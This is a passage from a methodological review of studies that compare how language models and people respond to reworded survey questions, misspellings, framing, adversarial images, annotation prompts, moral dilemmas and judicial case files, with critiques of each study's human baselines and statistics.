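| Turn a choice into a statement to agree with | Agree | 176 |
| Ask about forbidding something instead of not allowing it | Answer differently, though the result is the same | 40 |
| Reverse the order of the options | Favour the top of a written list | 271 |
| Add "don't know" beside a middle option | Split between the two if they have no opinion | 126 |
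| Remove the middle option | Stay near the middle instead of moving to an extreme | 126 |

For the other 1,839 pairs, they misspelled 613 questions in three ways. One method put a random wrong letter into about a fifth of the words. Another swapped two letters inside each longer word. The third scrambled everything between the first and last letters, which produced text such as "pvarite citziens sluhod be aewolld". They defined a human-like model as one that shifts in the same direction as people on the five biases and ignores the misspellings.

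The study tested seven models based on Llama 2 and two versions of GPT-3.5, all now several generations old. Each model gave 50 valid answers to each version of a question. The study left out GPT-4 because it gave only about 21 valid answers in 50 attempts, often replying instead that it was a language model.

### How the change score works

For response order, the score compares how often a model picks the same option in two positions. Suppose a model picks "very important" 20 times out of 50 when it is listed first and 14 times out of 50 when it is listed last. The difference is 12 percentage points (40% minus 28%). Tjuatja and colleagues averaged such differences over all 271 questions and tested whether the average differed from zero. They counted a model as human-like on that bias if the average was statistically significant and had the expected sign, regardless of its size.

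The paper's printed formula does not match its description of the results. The formula subtracts the count for the first position from the count for the last, which gives −12 in the example. Yet the paper treats positive scores as human-like and says that people favour the top of a written list. This mismatch matters for Llama2-70b, which scored +5.1 and which the paper describes as the most human-like model. If the printed formula produced this score, the model favoured the end of the list, unlike the people in written surveys.

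None of the nine models followed the human pattern on all five biases, and every model responded to at least some of the misspellings. The evidence for the second finding varies widely between models. The full results include 15 spelling tests per model, one for each combination of misspelling and bias score. All 15 were significant for Llama2-13b, but only one was for Llama2-70b.

Rewording questions to invite agreement made GPT-3.5 Turbo choose the suggested answer about 6 percentage points more often. Scrambling the letters in the original questions made it choose that answer 29 points less often.

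Further training on human feedback also seemed to affect how models reacted. The Llama 2 chat models, which had this training, generally reacted less than the original models to the survey biases but more to misspellings. A model that reproduced the overall spread of American opinion did not necessarily share people's response biases.

### Where the human results came from

Tjuatja and colleagues did not give the altered questions to people, and they acknowledge that this limited them to comparing general trends. The research they cite on misspellings is mainly about word recognition and language software. A respondent who can read misspelled words might still answer a survey question differently, for example by losing patience with deciphering half the sentence and picking any option. In 2024, Tjuatja and colleagues were assuming that misspellings do not change people's answers. Later experiments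 measured people's answers to questions with typos.

Some of their rewordings also changed the meaning. The classic research on "allow" and "forbid" compared two ways of describing the same ban. In one of their pairs, however, the original question asks whether voting is a privilege that the state can limit if citizens don't meet some requirements, while the altered version asks whether voting is a fundamental right that should not be forbidden in any way. Someone who thinks that voting is a right but that prisoners should lose it could reject both. A model that answers the two questions differently has therefore not necessarily shown the classic bias, or any bias.

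How option order affects people's answers depends on how the survey is conducted. People tend to favour early options when they read a list and late options when an interviewer reads it aloud. Rupprecht and colleagues had expected their models to favour the first option, and compared them to people in oral surveys when the models favoured the last one instead. A model that favoured the first option would also have counted as human-like, because it would have matched people who read the list themselves. If an evaluator chooses the human baseline after seeing the model's answers, almost any order effect can look human.

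Assumptions can also come to look like findings as researchers cite one another. Rupprecht and colleagues assume that typos and paraphrases don't affect people, citing Tjuatja and colleagues. But Tjuatja and colleagues had not measured this. The three changes they treated as harmless were all misspellings, and two of the five changes they expected to shift people's answers were rewordings.

The standard for robustness was also stricter than people could be expected to meet. Rupprecht and colleagues called a model fully robust on a question only if its 25 answers had exactly the same distribution before and after the change. The two most robust models often met this standard on more than half of the questions, while the smallest model met it on fewer than 5%. Two groups of 25 people would rarely give identical distributions of answers even to the same unaltered question.

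### Paraphrases in 2026

Newer studies still often include no human participants. In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) gave five models 200 opinion questions, each with five paraphrases. The models could answer only "yes", "no" or "neither". For each question, they calculated the share of the five answers that matched the most common one. The most consistent model, DeepSeek Reasoner, averaged about 91%, or roughly one deviating answer for every two questions.

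That sounds fairly steady, but there is no human figure to compare it with. It is also unclear how many of the deviating answers were mistakes. One of the two researchers checked that the paraphrases were equivalent, but the researchers' own example suggests that some were not. The original question is whether higher education should be free for students, and one paraphrase is whether it would be fair to make university accessible "without financial burden". Someone could support free tuition and still expect students to pay their own rent, which is part of the financial burden.

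A high consistency rate can also be misleading, because a model that answers "yes" to almost everything will rarely contradict itself. Alhetelah and Ahmad calculated Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest at 0.67, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.31 despite its high raw consistency. A human baseline would need the same correction, since people also tend to agree with what a survey suggests.

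### Image changes that were supposed to fool only machines

Computer vision research has tested one invariance that humans were assumed to have. An adversarial image is one altered to make a model misclassify it. The alteration can be too faint for a person to notice and still make a model label a school bus as an ostrich. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) noted that nobody had thoroughly investigated the common belief among researchers that such alterations do not affect human vision.

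Researchers added a stage to each of ten vision models that blurs an image roughly as the eye does, then designed image alterations that fooled all ten models at once. They showed the images to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

An alteration might cause mistakes just by making the picture harder to see. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned the same alteration upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped alteration added almost the same amount of visual noise but lost nearly all of its effect on models. People still made more mistakes with the adversarial images than with the controls. On the cat and dog pictures, for instance, 22 of 35 participants were less accurate with the adversarial images.

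In another condition, neither label was correct. Participants might see an aeroplane altered to make a model classify it as a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the label the alteration was designed to produce more often than chance. The alterations therefore pushed people towards particular wrong answers, as they did with models.

These alterations were larger than those usually used against models, and they generally did not fool people who could look for as long as they liked. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used smaller alterations and set no time limit. They showed people two almost identical versions of a picture and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. In some trials the picture showed something else entirely, such as an omelette. Each of the three main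 experiments had nearly 400 participants.

People's choices leaned in the direction the models predicted, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, but the effect was tiny. In one experiment with these smallest alterations, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A neural network that had not been used to design the alterations made the predicted choice 85.3% of the time.

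These results show that the alterations affect people, but they also support the claim that people are much less affected than the network. When participants had to name the object in a single altered picture, they made few errors even with alterations eight times as strong. An evaluator who says that people are robust to these changes therefore needs to state a threshold and a task.

Other experiments show how much the human result depends on experimental design. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could predict the labels machines would give to many kinds of adversarial image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that this agreement was weak and fell almost to chance after the researchers controlled for factors such as which images and labels participants saw. Neither result settles how people respond to faint alterations like those Veerabadran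 and colleagues used, because many of the images in this debate were conspicuously strange.

Elsayed and colleagues define an adversarial image as one designed to cause a mistake. If it were defined as one that makes a model disagree with people, people could never be fooled, because their answers would be correct by definition. To decide which label was correct, they used the label that people had given to the unaltered picture. Someone evaluating a language model can similarly use people's careful judgments as the standard for a task without assuming that people always meet it.

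### Where people did stay accurate

People are sometimes as robust as evaluators assume. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to test vision models. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected a new set of test photographs for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, closely following the original procedure. Models were 11% to 14% less accurate on the new set.

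*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) tested five trained people on the original ImageNet photographs and a newer set. Their accuracy was the same on both sets, while every model's accuracy fell on the newer one. The comparison is convincing because the people and the models classified images from the same sets. But it applies to people who had trained for a task with 1,000 categories, some of which most people would not recognise. Five participants are also too few to show how much trained people vary.

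The reason for the models' decline is less clear. Other researchers later argued that most of it came from a statistical bias in how the new photographs were selected, which made them harder than the originals. If so, the trained people coped with photographs that were somewhat harder as well as unfamiliar.

Models have improved a great deal since the earlier human studies. Veerabadran and colleagues noted in 2023 that the gap in robustness was narrowing as models and training sets grew, and that machines already surpassed people on some types of visual noise. *LAION-C* (2025) tested newer models on heavily distorted pictures. Models usually matched or exceeded human performance when stickers or geometric shapes covered part of the picture, and some beat people by a large margin on pictures with a checkerboard pattern of light and dark squares. The general claim that human vision is more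 robust than machine vision would be wrong for these distortions, though it was a reasonable summary of earlier research.

### Test items that a model may remember

Published baselines are easiest to find for famous problems, which probably appear in language models' training data. Many texts that describe the disease problem also give the 1981 percentages and explain why the two versions are equivalent.

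This could distort the comparison in either direction. If a model recognises the problem and recalls the explanation, it may give the same answer to both versions while still being sensitive to gain and loss wording elsewhere. If it recalls the percentages, it may copy the human reversal.

An evaluator can test for this by writing new scenarios with the same structure. For example, a flood might threaten 900 paintings, with one plan certain to save 300 and another having a one-third chance of saving all 900. The evaluator then measures the gap between the gain and loss wordings for both the old and the new problems. The gaps in this table are invented.

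| Gap on the disease problem | Average gap on new scenarios | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 40 points | The model recognised the famous problem and corrected for it |
| 50 points | 10 points | The model reproduced the published human result |
| 40 points | 40 points | The sensitivity does not depend on remembering the problem |

Researchers can also write a mirrored item, which keeps the familiar wording but changes a detail that should change the answer. If the bat in the bat-and-ball question cost a dollar, instead of a dollar more than the ball, the correct answer would change from 5 cents to 10. A model that still answers 5 cents is probably recalling the original.

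The same approach works for the disease problem. An evaluator could use the version about deaths but reduce the certain loss from 400 deaths to 200 and leave the gamble unchanged. The gamble would then lead to 400 deaths on average, twice as many as the certain option. A model that still takes the gamble may be repeating the usual human response to the word "die".

Neither test is conclusive. A new scenario may produce a different gap because its subject is different. Among both accountants and students, for example, business problems produced slightly smaller framing effects than the disease problem. An evaluator therefore needs several new scenarios, and ideally human answers to them. This limits comparisons that rely on published baselines, because a problem old enough to have one is probably also in the model's training text, and a new problem has no baseline until someone gives it to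 people.

### A 64.5-point shift without a human group

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, report a larger shift than the one in the original disease problem. They asked 82 models to imagine voting between options A and B, where anyone who chooses A survives and anyone who chooses B dies unless enough others also choose B. One wording stressed the reader's own survival, and the other stressed that everyone could survive.

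Each model answered each wording 20 times. Models chose B in 4.3% of trials under the first wording and 68.8% under the second, a difference of 64.5 points. Excluding refusals and other invalid replies, the figures are 4.5% and 76.5%, a difference of 72 points. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the three DeepSeek models moved only from 25% to 35%.

Wang and Zhang call the two wordings logically equivalent and give a table of outcomes to support this. The table below compares what the two prompts state.

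| Situation | First wording | Second wording |
|---|---|---|
| You choose A, and most people choose A | You survive | Only B voters are said to die, so your survival is implied |
| You choose A, and most people choose B | You survive | Everyone survives |
| You choose B, and most people choose B | No outcome stated, so your survival is implied | Everyone survives |
| You choose B, and most people choose A | You die | You die |
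| Exactly half choose B | A voters survive, and B voters are not said to die | No outcome stated |

A reasonable reader would infer the same outcomes from both wordings except when the vote is tied. Wang and Zhang count a tie as a win for B, but the second wording doesn't include this rule. It also doesn't specify who votes, whereas the first wording requires every living human to vote. The prompts are therefore nearly equivalent. An exact tie is unlikely enough that the missing rule probably explains little of the shift.

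The wording could matter more because of what it suggests about the other voters. B is safer if other people are likely to choose it. A reader who assumes that everyone has received the same text might expect more votes for B when the text emphasises that everyone can survive. If that reader cares about saving others as well as surviving, choosing A under the first wording and B under the second could be reasonable. The models had to answer with a single letter, so the experiment does not show whether they reasoned this way.

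Without human answers, we can't tell whether the models are unusually sensitive. They would look much like people if people also moved from about 5% to 70%, but far more sensitive if about half of people chose B under both wordings. The 50-point gap from the disease problem can't replace the missing data, because that problem involves different choices and doesn't depend on what other people do.

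Wang and Zhang also suggest that models are more sensitive to framing when they can't communicate with one another. Their experiment didn't test this because it had no comparison group of models that could communicate. To test whether framing affects people less, researchers could give people and models the same two wordings, each stating every outcome, including the result of a tie.

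## Experiments that give people and models the same material

An evaluator can measure how people respond, rather than guess, by giving them the same texts and instructions as the model. Researchers have collected several such baselines since 2025. They often conclude that models are or are not "human-like", but that term can mean that a change to the material shifts the responses of people and the model in the same direction, by the same amount, or on the same items.

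In this invented example, an evaluator rewords four questions and records how many percentage points the share of "yes" answers rises.

| Question | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 30 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 40 | 2 |
| Average | 5 | 25 | 5 |

Both models shift in the same direction as people. Each of Model A's shifts is five times the human shift on the same question, so its correlation with people is 1. Model B's average shift matches the human average, but it shifts most on the questions where people shift least. An evaluator would call Model A human-like if they reported only correlations, but would choose Model B if they reported only averages.

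Real results can resemble Model A. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes simulated survey respondents who read differently framed news about crime, terrorism, health care and economic stimulus. When a Qwen model played respondents with given demographic characteristics, its framing effects had a correlation of 0.85 with those of real people. But the model's framing effects averaged 0.64 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for people. The human figures were a published baseline, taken from earlier studies.

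### The same instructions for annotators and models

Li and colleagues compared in detail how people and models respond to ordinary edits to a prompt. They used four annotation tasks, in which a person or model labels each text: rating its offensiveness, rating its politeness, detecting irony and naming the emotion it conveys.

The researchers wrote a base prompt for each task and sorted their edits into two categories. They expected little effect on people from "neutral" edits, including typos, capital letters, punctuation, synonyms and a new order of labels. They expected a larger effect from "sensitive" edits, including different labels, added definitions, a request for a confidence score, and remarks such as "Please be careful with your rating".

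The five models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon3-7B and Mistral-7B, all from 2023 or 2024. Each model gave 100 answers for every combination of prompt and text, and the final data covered 9,329 texts. People did only the offensiveness and emotion tasks, on a much smaller set of texts, with the base prompt and nine edited prompts for each task. Ten annotators in the United States answered each combination, and each annotator saw only one version of the prompt per task. Even this limited human study cost £2,400.

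Annotators often disagree about a text even when they have the same prompt. Li and colleagues therefore compared the full distribution of answers under each prompt, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Let *pᵢ* be the share of answers that chose label *i* under the base prompt, *qᵢ* the share under the edited prompt, and *mᵢ* the average of the two. The divergence is

JSD = ½ Σ *pᵢ* log₂(*pᵢ*/*mᵢ*) + ½ Σ *qᵢ* log₂(*qᵢ*/*mᵢ*).

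It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no label in common.

Suppose 80% of answers are "slightly offensive" and 20% are "offensive" under the base prompt, and the edit changes these shares to 40% and 60%. The averages are 60% and 40%. The sum for the base prompt is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.13, and the sum for the edited prompt is about 0.12, so the divergence, which is their mean, is about 0.12. Some software reports the square root instead, here 0.35. The paper does not specify which version its scores use, so they are more useful for comparing edits than for judging how large any one shift was.

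The divergence also has no sign, so it would be the same if the shares had moved from 40% and 60% to 80% and 20%. These scores therefore measure how much the answers changed but not whether people and models moved in the same direction.

### What the annotators responded to

The average divergence was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. Noise raises the score, and the human distributions were much noisier because they were based on ten answers rather than 100, so the higher average doesn't mean that people were more sensitive. The variation in scores is more informative. The standard deviation was 0.14 for models and 0.03 for people, so a model's score depended much more on which edit it received.

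The table gives the results for offensiveness. The models' column shows the average of the five published scores, and the last column shows whether the change in people's answers was statistically significant.

| Edit | People | Models | Significant for people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Or" becomes "and" before the last label | 0.31 | 0.06 | No |
| "Offensive" becomes "offensiv" in the labels | 0.29 | 0.23 | No |
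| Labels in capitals | 0.30 | 0.25 | No |
| Labels in reverse order | 0.32 | 0.27 | Yes |
| "Please be careful with your rating" | 0.30 | 0.09 | No |
| Definitions of the task and labels | 0.33 | 0.27 | Yes |
| Request for a confidence score | 0.33 | 0.35 | Yes |
| New labels, from "not offensive" to "extreme" | 0.33 | 0.33 | Yes |
| A scale from 1 to 7 | 0.35 | 0.47 | Yes |

Changing "or" to "and" hardly alters the prompt, so people's score of 0.31 is probably close to what they would get with no edit. Reversing the labels raised their score only to 0.32, but it raised the models' score from 0.06 to 0.27. This supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that reversed labels affect models more than people.

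To test whether people responded at all, Li and colleagues used a chi-square test. For each label, it compares the observed number of answers, *O*, with the number expected if the edit made no difference, *E*:

χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)²/*E*.

With the results added across all texts, eight of the 18 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, including two of the eight for neutral edits and six of the ten for sensitive edits.

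The two neutral edits that affected people were reversed labels in the offensiveness task (χ² = 607.2) and misspelt labels in the emotion task (χ² = 469.9). Neither edit had a significant effect in the other task. The misspelt offensiveness labels only lost a final "e", while the misspelt emotion labels included "turst", "feer" and "pried". Since "pried" is a real word, someone skimming 13 labels might not recognise it as "pride". A reversed offensiveness scale could confuse a person who expects it to start with the mildest label, whereas emotions have no natural order.

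The result for reversed labels is not very strong. It was significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level, and with 18 tests, about one would reach the 5% level by chance if no edit had any effect. The result for misspelt emotion labels was significant at the 1% level. The two strongest results, both significant at the 0.1% level, were for the seven-point scale and for near-synonyms for the emotions. Those edits also changed what the annotators had to decide, because "grief" is stronger than "sadness", and an annotator who finds a text "moderately offensive" has to work out which number on the scale that means.

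Other features of the design may have made people look steadier than models. Li and colleagues chose six of the nine edits for each task because they had caused large, medium or small changes in the models' answers. That choice guaranteed widely varying scores for models but not for people. The researchers acknowledge that annotators may also have stopped reading the instructions after a few texts. Someone who didn't notice that "or" had become "and" would appear robust to the change. This explanation is weaker for the misspelt emotion labels, which also appeared beside the answer buttons.

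The study gives little evidence on whether the edits affected people and models on the same texts. Li and colleagues found that people mostly responded to the edits that affected models most. Ranking the nine edits by the chi-square results for people and by the average divergence for models gives a rank correlation of about 0.7 for offensiveness and 0.3 for emotion. Both figures are rough because each task had only nine edits. The main exception was the request to be careful, which had a significant effect on people in the emotion task but barely affected the models.

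These results may also overstate how sensitive newer models are. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest of the five, was generally the most robust, and all five are now at least two years old.

### Positive and negative versions of real sentences

Correlations between people's and models' responses come closer to testing whether the same items are affected. In *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky (2025) took 1,000 real texts that were clearly positive or negative, reframed each one in a positive or negative light, and asked people to judge its sentiment. They then tested eleven models on the same material. The paper was last revised in January 2026, so it doesn't cover later models.

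All eleven models responded in a broadly human-like way, with correlations of at least 0.52. Positive reframing affected both people and models more than negative reframing did. This is good evidence that reframing shifts people and models in similar directions. The evidence that they agree on individual items is more mixed, because at a correlation of 0.52 a model's responses account for only about 27% of the variation in people's. The correlation also can't show whether the shifts were the same size, as Model A in the invented example illustrates.

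GPT models had the lowest correlations with people. That counts against them only if a model should share people's reactions to framing, and Lior and colleagues leave open whether it should. Reframing a text can also give a reader a reason to judge it differently. For example, a more positive rating is sensible if a sentence about losing a job now also mentions finding a better one.

### Students and models facing the same risks

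Chandramouli and Gernand used scenarios much like the disease problem, with 600 people, hectares of land or other units at risk. In November 2026, they collected 11,519 choices from six models released in 2024 and 2025: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick. Without extra information, these models showed the framing gaps of 27 to 79 points mentioned earlier.

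The 198 students could open up to four cards with more information before each choice. Across all decisions, they chose the safe option 67% of the time in gain scenarios and 56% in loss scenarios, a gap of 11 points. When they opened no cards or only one, the gap was 19 points (interval 8 to 30). The students and models shifted in the same direction. The models appear to have shifted more, but the design does not support comparing the sizes of the shifts.

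The students first made decisions about an outbreak and a reserve fund, worded as gains, and then about a storm and a wildfire, worded as losses, so the topic and the order changed along with the wording. People may be more willing to gamble with municipal equipment than with lives, which would create a gap between the gain and loss decisions even if the wording had no effect. The students may also have been getting tired, since they opened all four cards in 54% of the gain decisions but only 34% of the loss decisions. The models instead received every topic in both wordings and started a new conversation each time.

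The models' results show that testing only one wording per topic can be misleading. In the scenarios the students saw, GPT-4.1 had a gap of at most 2 points after reading two cards. When the researchers swapped the wordings, describing the outbreak in terms of deaths and the storm in terms of equipment saved, the gap was 22 points. An evaluator who used only the students' version would have concluded that GPT-4.1 was robust. Most of the difference came from the outbreak described in terms of deaths, which closely resembles the famous disease problem.

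The exact sentences also affected the gap. Without cards, it varied between paraphrases by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model, even though the numbers and the gain or loss wording stayed the same. A better human comparison would use several paraphrases, randomise the order of the scenarios, and show each topic in gain wording to half of the students and in loss wording to the other half.

### Reasoning models, conversational models and people

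In the experiment by Ge and colleagues, neither the 360 human participants nor the reasoning models reacted much to the order of two gambles or to a switch from gains to losses. The newest of the 20 models, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were from late 2025.

But people did not make the same choices as the reasoning models. Across all the questions and versions, the highest correlation between people's choices and those of any leading model was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Ge and colleagues group with the conversational models. Reasoning models correlated even less with people, because they nearly always took the option with the higher average payoff. People and reasoning models therefore had similarly small sensitivities but different preferences.

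The result on gains and losses also needs care, because these versions did not describe the same facts. In one pair, the options were an 80% chance of winning 5,000 or a certain gain of 3,500. The loss version replaced them with an 80% chance of losing 5,000 or a certain loss of 3,500. A person who simply wants the higher average payoff should take the gamble in the first version and the certain loss in the second. Ge and colleagues therefore measured consistency as

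1 − the average of |*p*(gain) − (1 − *p*(loss))|,

where *p* is the share of choices that went to one particular option, such as the gamble.

Suppose 20% of people gamble for gains and 80% gamble to avoid losses, the usual human pattern in the disease problem. Their consistency score would still be a perfect 1, because |0.2 − (1 − 0.8)| = 0. A group that split evenly on both questions would also score 1. A high score therefore doesn't show that people ignore whether the options are worded as "saved" or "die".

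The result on order is easier to interpret, because swapping two gambles changes nothing about them, but it describes the group, not individuals. If some people always pick the first option and an equal number always pick the second, the share of the group choosing each gamble will stay the same when the order changes.

Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble. People's choices moved toward the option with the higher average payoff, while the leading models' choices moved away from it, especially among the conversational models. Neither shift is clearly a mistake, because 20 past payoffs give only a rough idea of the true odds.

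### Moral dilemmas with added context

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested changes to moral dilemmas that many people would consider morally relevant. They gave 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, dilemmas in which someone could help others by breaking a moral rule. They modified the dilemmas by spelling out the benefit of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with close relations such as family. They also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, and each person saw only one version of each.

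All three changes made people more willing to break the rule, by 12.2 percentage points when family was involved, 10.5 when the suffering was vivid and 8.3 when the benefit was explicit. Most models also became more willing, typically by 5 to 15 points, but on average the models responded most to the explicit benefit. This difference from people is less certain than it looks because the models' averages cover up to 269 dilemmas per change, while people's cover only 20.

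Sauter and Schirmer also checked whether models shifted on the same dilemmas as people. For the best-matching model from each of six developers, the correlations with people's shifts ranged from −0.12 to 0.61. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people most often on the original dilemmas, at 65%. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B agreed on only 35% but had the two highest correlations with people's shifts. A model can therefore share people's judgments without sharing their sensitivities, or the other way around.

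But these correlations are imprecise. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant, and only three of the 18 correlations published for these models are that high. If the 132 people were spread evenly over the four versions, about 33 answered each version. The shift on a single dilemma would then have a margin of error of up to 24 points, about twice the largest average shift. Noise in the human data could explain many of the low correlations.

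### Models from 2026

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, compared newer models with people, but used only 20 human raters. They tested DeepSeek-v4-flash, MiMo-v2.5-pro, Dots3-note-preview and LongCat-2.0 on Chinese news headlines, writing one objective headline and several reworded versions for each event. The models rated how misleading each headline was and how severe the event was, both on five-point scales.

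Models rated a headline 0.33 to 1.06 points more misleading when it used a negative verb. The same change raised people's ratings by 0.76 points, based on 600 ratings by 20 people of headlines about 30 real events. The published test result implies a 95% interval of about 0.34 to 1.18 for people, which includes the estimates for three of the models. The estimate for LongCat-2.0, 0.33, is just below it. People and models moved in the same direction, but the sample is too small to establish that the effects are the same size, as Zhou and Zhang acknowledge.

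A higher rating may also be correct here, since a headline with a loaded verb is arguably more misleading. The severity ratings are a better test of robustness because the event stays the same. Emotional headlines with an approximate number raised the models' severity ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and adding the article's text reduced the bias by 54% to 80%. Zhou and Zhang report no human figures for severity, so it is unclear whether people's ratings would have shifted less.

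In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), people appeared steadier than some models. The wording of a statement affected people's initial opinions on two topics, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, but had no significant effect on how much their opinions changed afterwards. When models simulated these changes, starting from each participant's initial view, the wording had a significant effect for Claude Opus 4.6 on universal basic income and for Gemini 3 Flash on basic income and weight-loss drugs.

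An evaluator could call people sensitive or robust, depending on whether the test used their first opinions or later changes in those opinions. The models were imitating participants rather than giving their own opinions, so shifts in their answers are good evidence of a flaw in the simulation but weaker evidence of how they would respond if asked directly.

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Pro, but no people. They compared the models with an economic theory and earlier human studies, and they list the lack of a matched experiment as a limitation. The models chose between standard and premium versions of 100 products. Before each choice, a cue presented the purchase as either a pleasure or a practical need. In one pair of cues, the first described a shopper considering an upgrade, and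 the second described a shopper replacing something who didn't want to overpay.

Every model chose the premium product more often after the pleasure cues than after the practical ones, and the average model did so more than twice as often. Earlier human studies found an effect in the same direction. The shift is a reasonable response to many of the cues, because a shopper who wants an upgrade probably wants a better product. Paying with a gift card instead of a checking account is less obviously relevant, and this cue had the smallest effect, increasing premium choices by 36%.

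According to the theory, a pleasure cue should make people care less about price and more about quality. Sun and colleagues could test this on ten of the models, and found both changes in 26% of the combinations of model and cue, when about 25% would show both by chance if each change were equally likely to go in either direction. The models' choices moved in the expected direction, but mostly without the changes in the importance of price and quality that the theory predicts for people.

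The study also casts doubt on whether reasoning makes models robust in general. Four Qwen 3 models were no less sensitive to the cues when they reasoned before answering, and two became more sensitive. Sauter and Schirmer likewise found only marginal differences when they turned reasoning on. The type of task may explain why Ge and colleagues found reasoning models so steady, since a model can calculate which gamble pays more on average but not whether a shopper should buy the fancier jam.

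## Judges and doctors compared with language models

Most of the people in these comparisons were students, annotators or members of the public. An evaluator who wants to use a model in a court or hospital needs a baseline from judges or doctors, which is harder to collect. Two legal experiments provide a baseline from judges, who read nearly the same case files as the models.

### A war-crimes appeal

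In 2016, Spamann and Klöhn published an experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided an appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A lower court had convicted a military leader of helping another army commit war crimes. His appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove "specific direction", meaning that he had aimed his help at the crimes themselves.

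The researchers varied two features of the case. Some judges received a precedent (an earlier ruling on the same legal question) in which the tribunal held that specific direction was unnecessary, which supports upholding the conviction, while the others received one that held it was necessary, which supports reversal. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Spamann and Klöhn later gave the same case to 91 law students.

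In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the paper's published differences between groups.

| Precedent supports | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
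| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Posner and Saran also estimated the average effect of each feature, and found that the judges responded to sympathy while the students and GPT-4o responded to precedent. Making the defendant unsympathetic raised the judges' rate of upholding the conviction by 35 percentage points (interval 8 to 61). It raised the students' rate by 1 point and lowered GPT-4o's by 6. A precedent for reversal lowered the rate by 32 points for students and 22 for GPT-4o. The estimate for judges was a 15-point increase, which was not statistically significant.

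The result for judges depends on very few people. When the precedent supported reversal, sympathy changed the rate at which judges upheld the conviction by only about 5 percentage points. Nearly all the effect comes from the first row of the table, where the percentages are consistent with four of ten judges upholding the conviction. The judges also upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often when the precedent supported reversal than when it supported the conviction. Posner and Saran think the small sample may explain this anomaly, but it may also explain the sympathy effect.

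It is also debatable whether the judges did anything wrong. The precedent was persuasive but not binding, so they were free to depart from it. Remorse after a war seems irrelevant to guilt, although a judge could arguably take it as a sign that the defendant had lacked criminal intent. None of the judges gave that reason or mentioned sympathy, so we can't tell from their written explanations why the remorse mattered.

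The judges and GPT-4o worked from similar but not identical material. The trial judgment and precedent came to about 200,000 words, which was too long for GPT-4o, so it used summaries it wrote itself. The judges had the full documents but only an hour to decide, so they can't have read everything either.

### Newer models on the same appeal

Posner and Saran (2025) reported no success in prompting GPT-4o to act more like a human judge. The 2026 version of their paper describes one prompt that did produce a sympathy effect, by asking GPT-4o to assess the conviction as a legal scholar. They report that GPT-4o agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic, which is the opposite of what the judges did, though they consider this result a step closer to the judges. When another prompt stated that real judges consider sympathy, GPT-4o still showed no sympathy effect, but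 it stopped responding to the precedent.

The 2026 version includes 14 further tests, covering seven models at two levels of randomness each. In 12 of them, the model's decisions were closer on average to the students' than to the judges'. Both exceptions were tests of GPT-4.1.

A model can be closer to the students than to the judges and still differ widely from the students. GPT-4o differed from the students by an average of 11 points and from the judges by 21. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model in the tests, differed from the students by 33 points and from the judges by about 59, so it was further from the students than GPT-4o was from the judges. A model that followed the precedent every time would be about 35 points from the students and 58 from the judges, so Gemini 3 Pro probably followed it almost every time.

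Among newer models, Llama 4 Scout responded to sympathy at both levels of randomness and GPT-4.1 at one, while Gemini 2.5 Pro responded in the opposite direction at one. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the subtle cues about the defendant because its summaries left them out. That explanation fits poorly with their method, because the cues appeared only in the statement of facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

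### Which state's law governs a car accident

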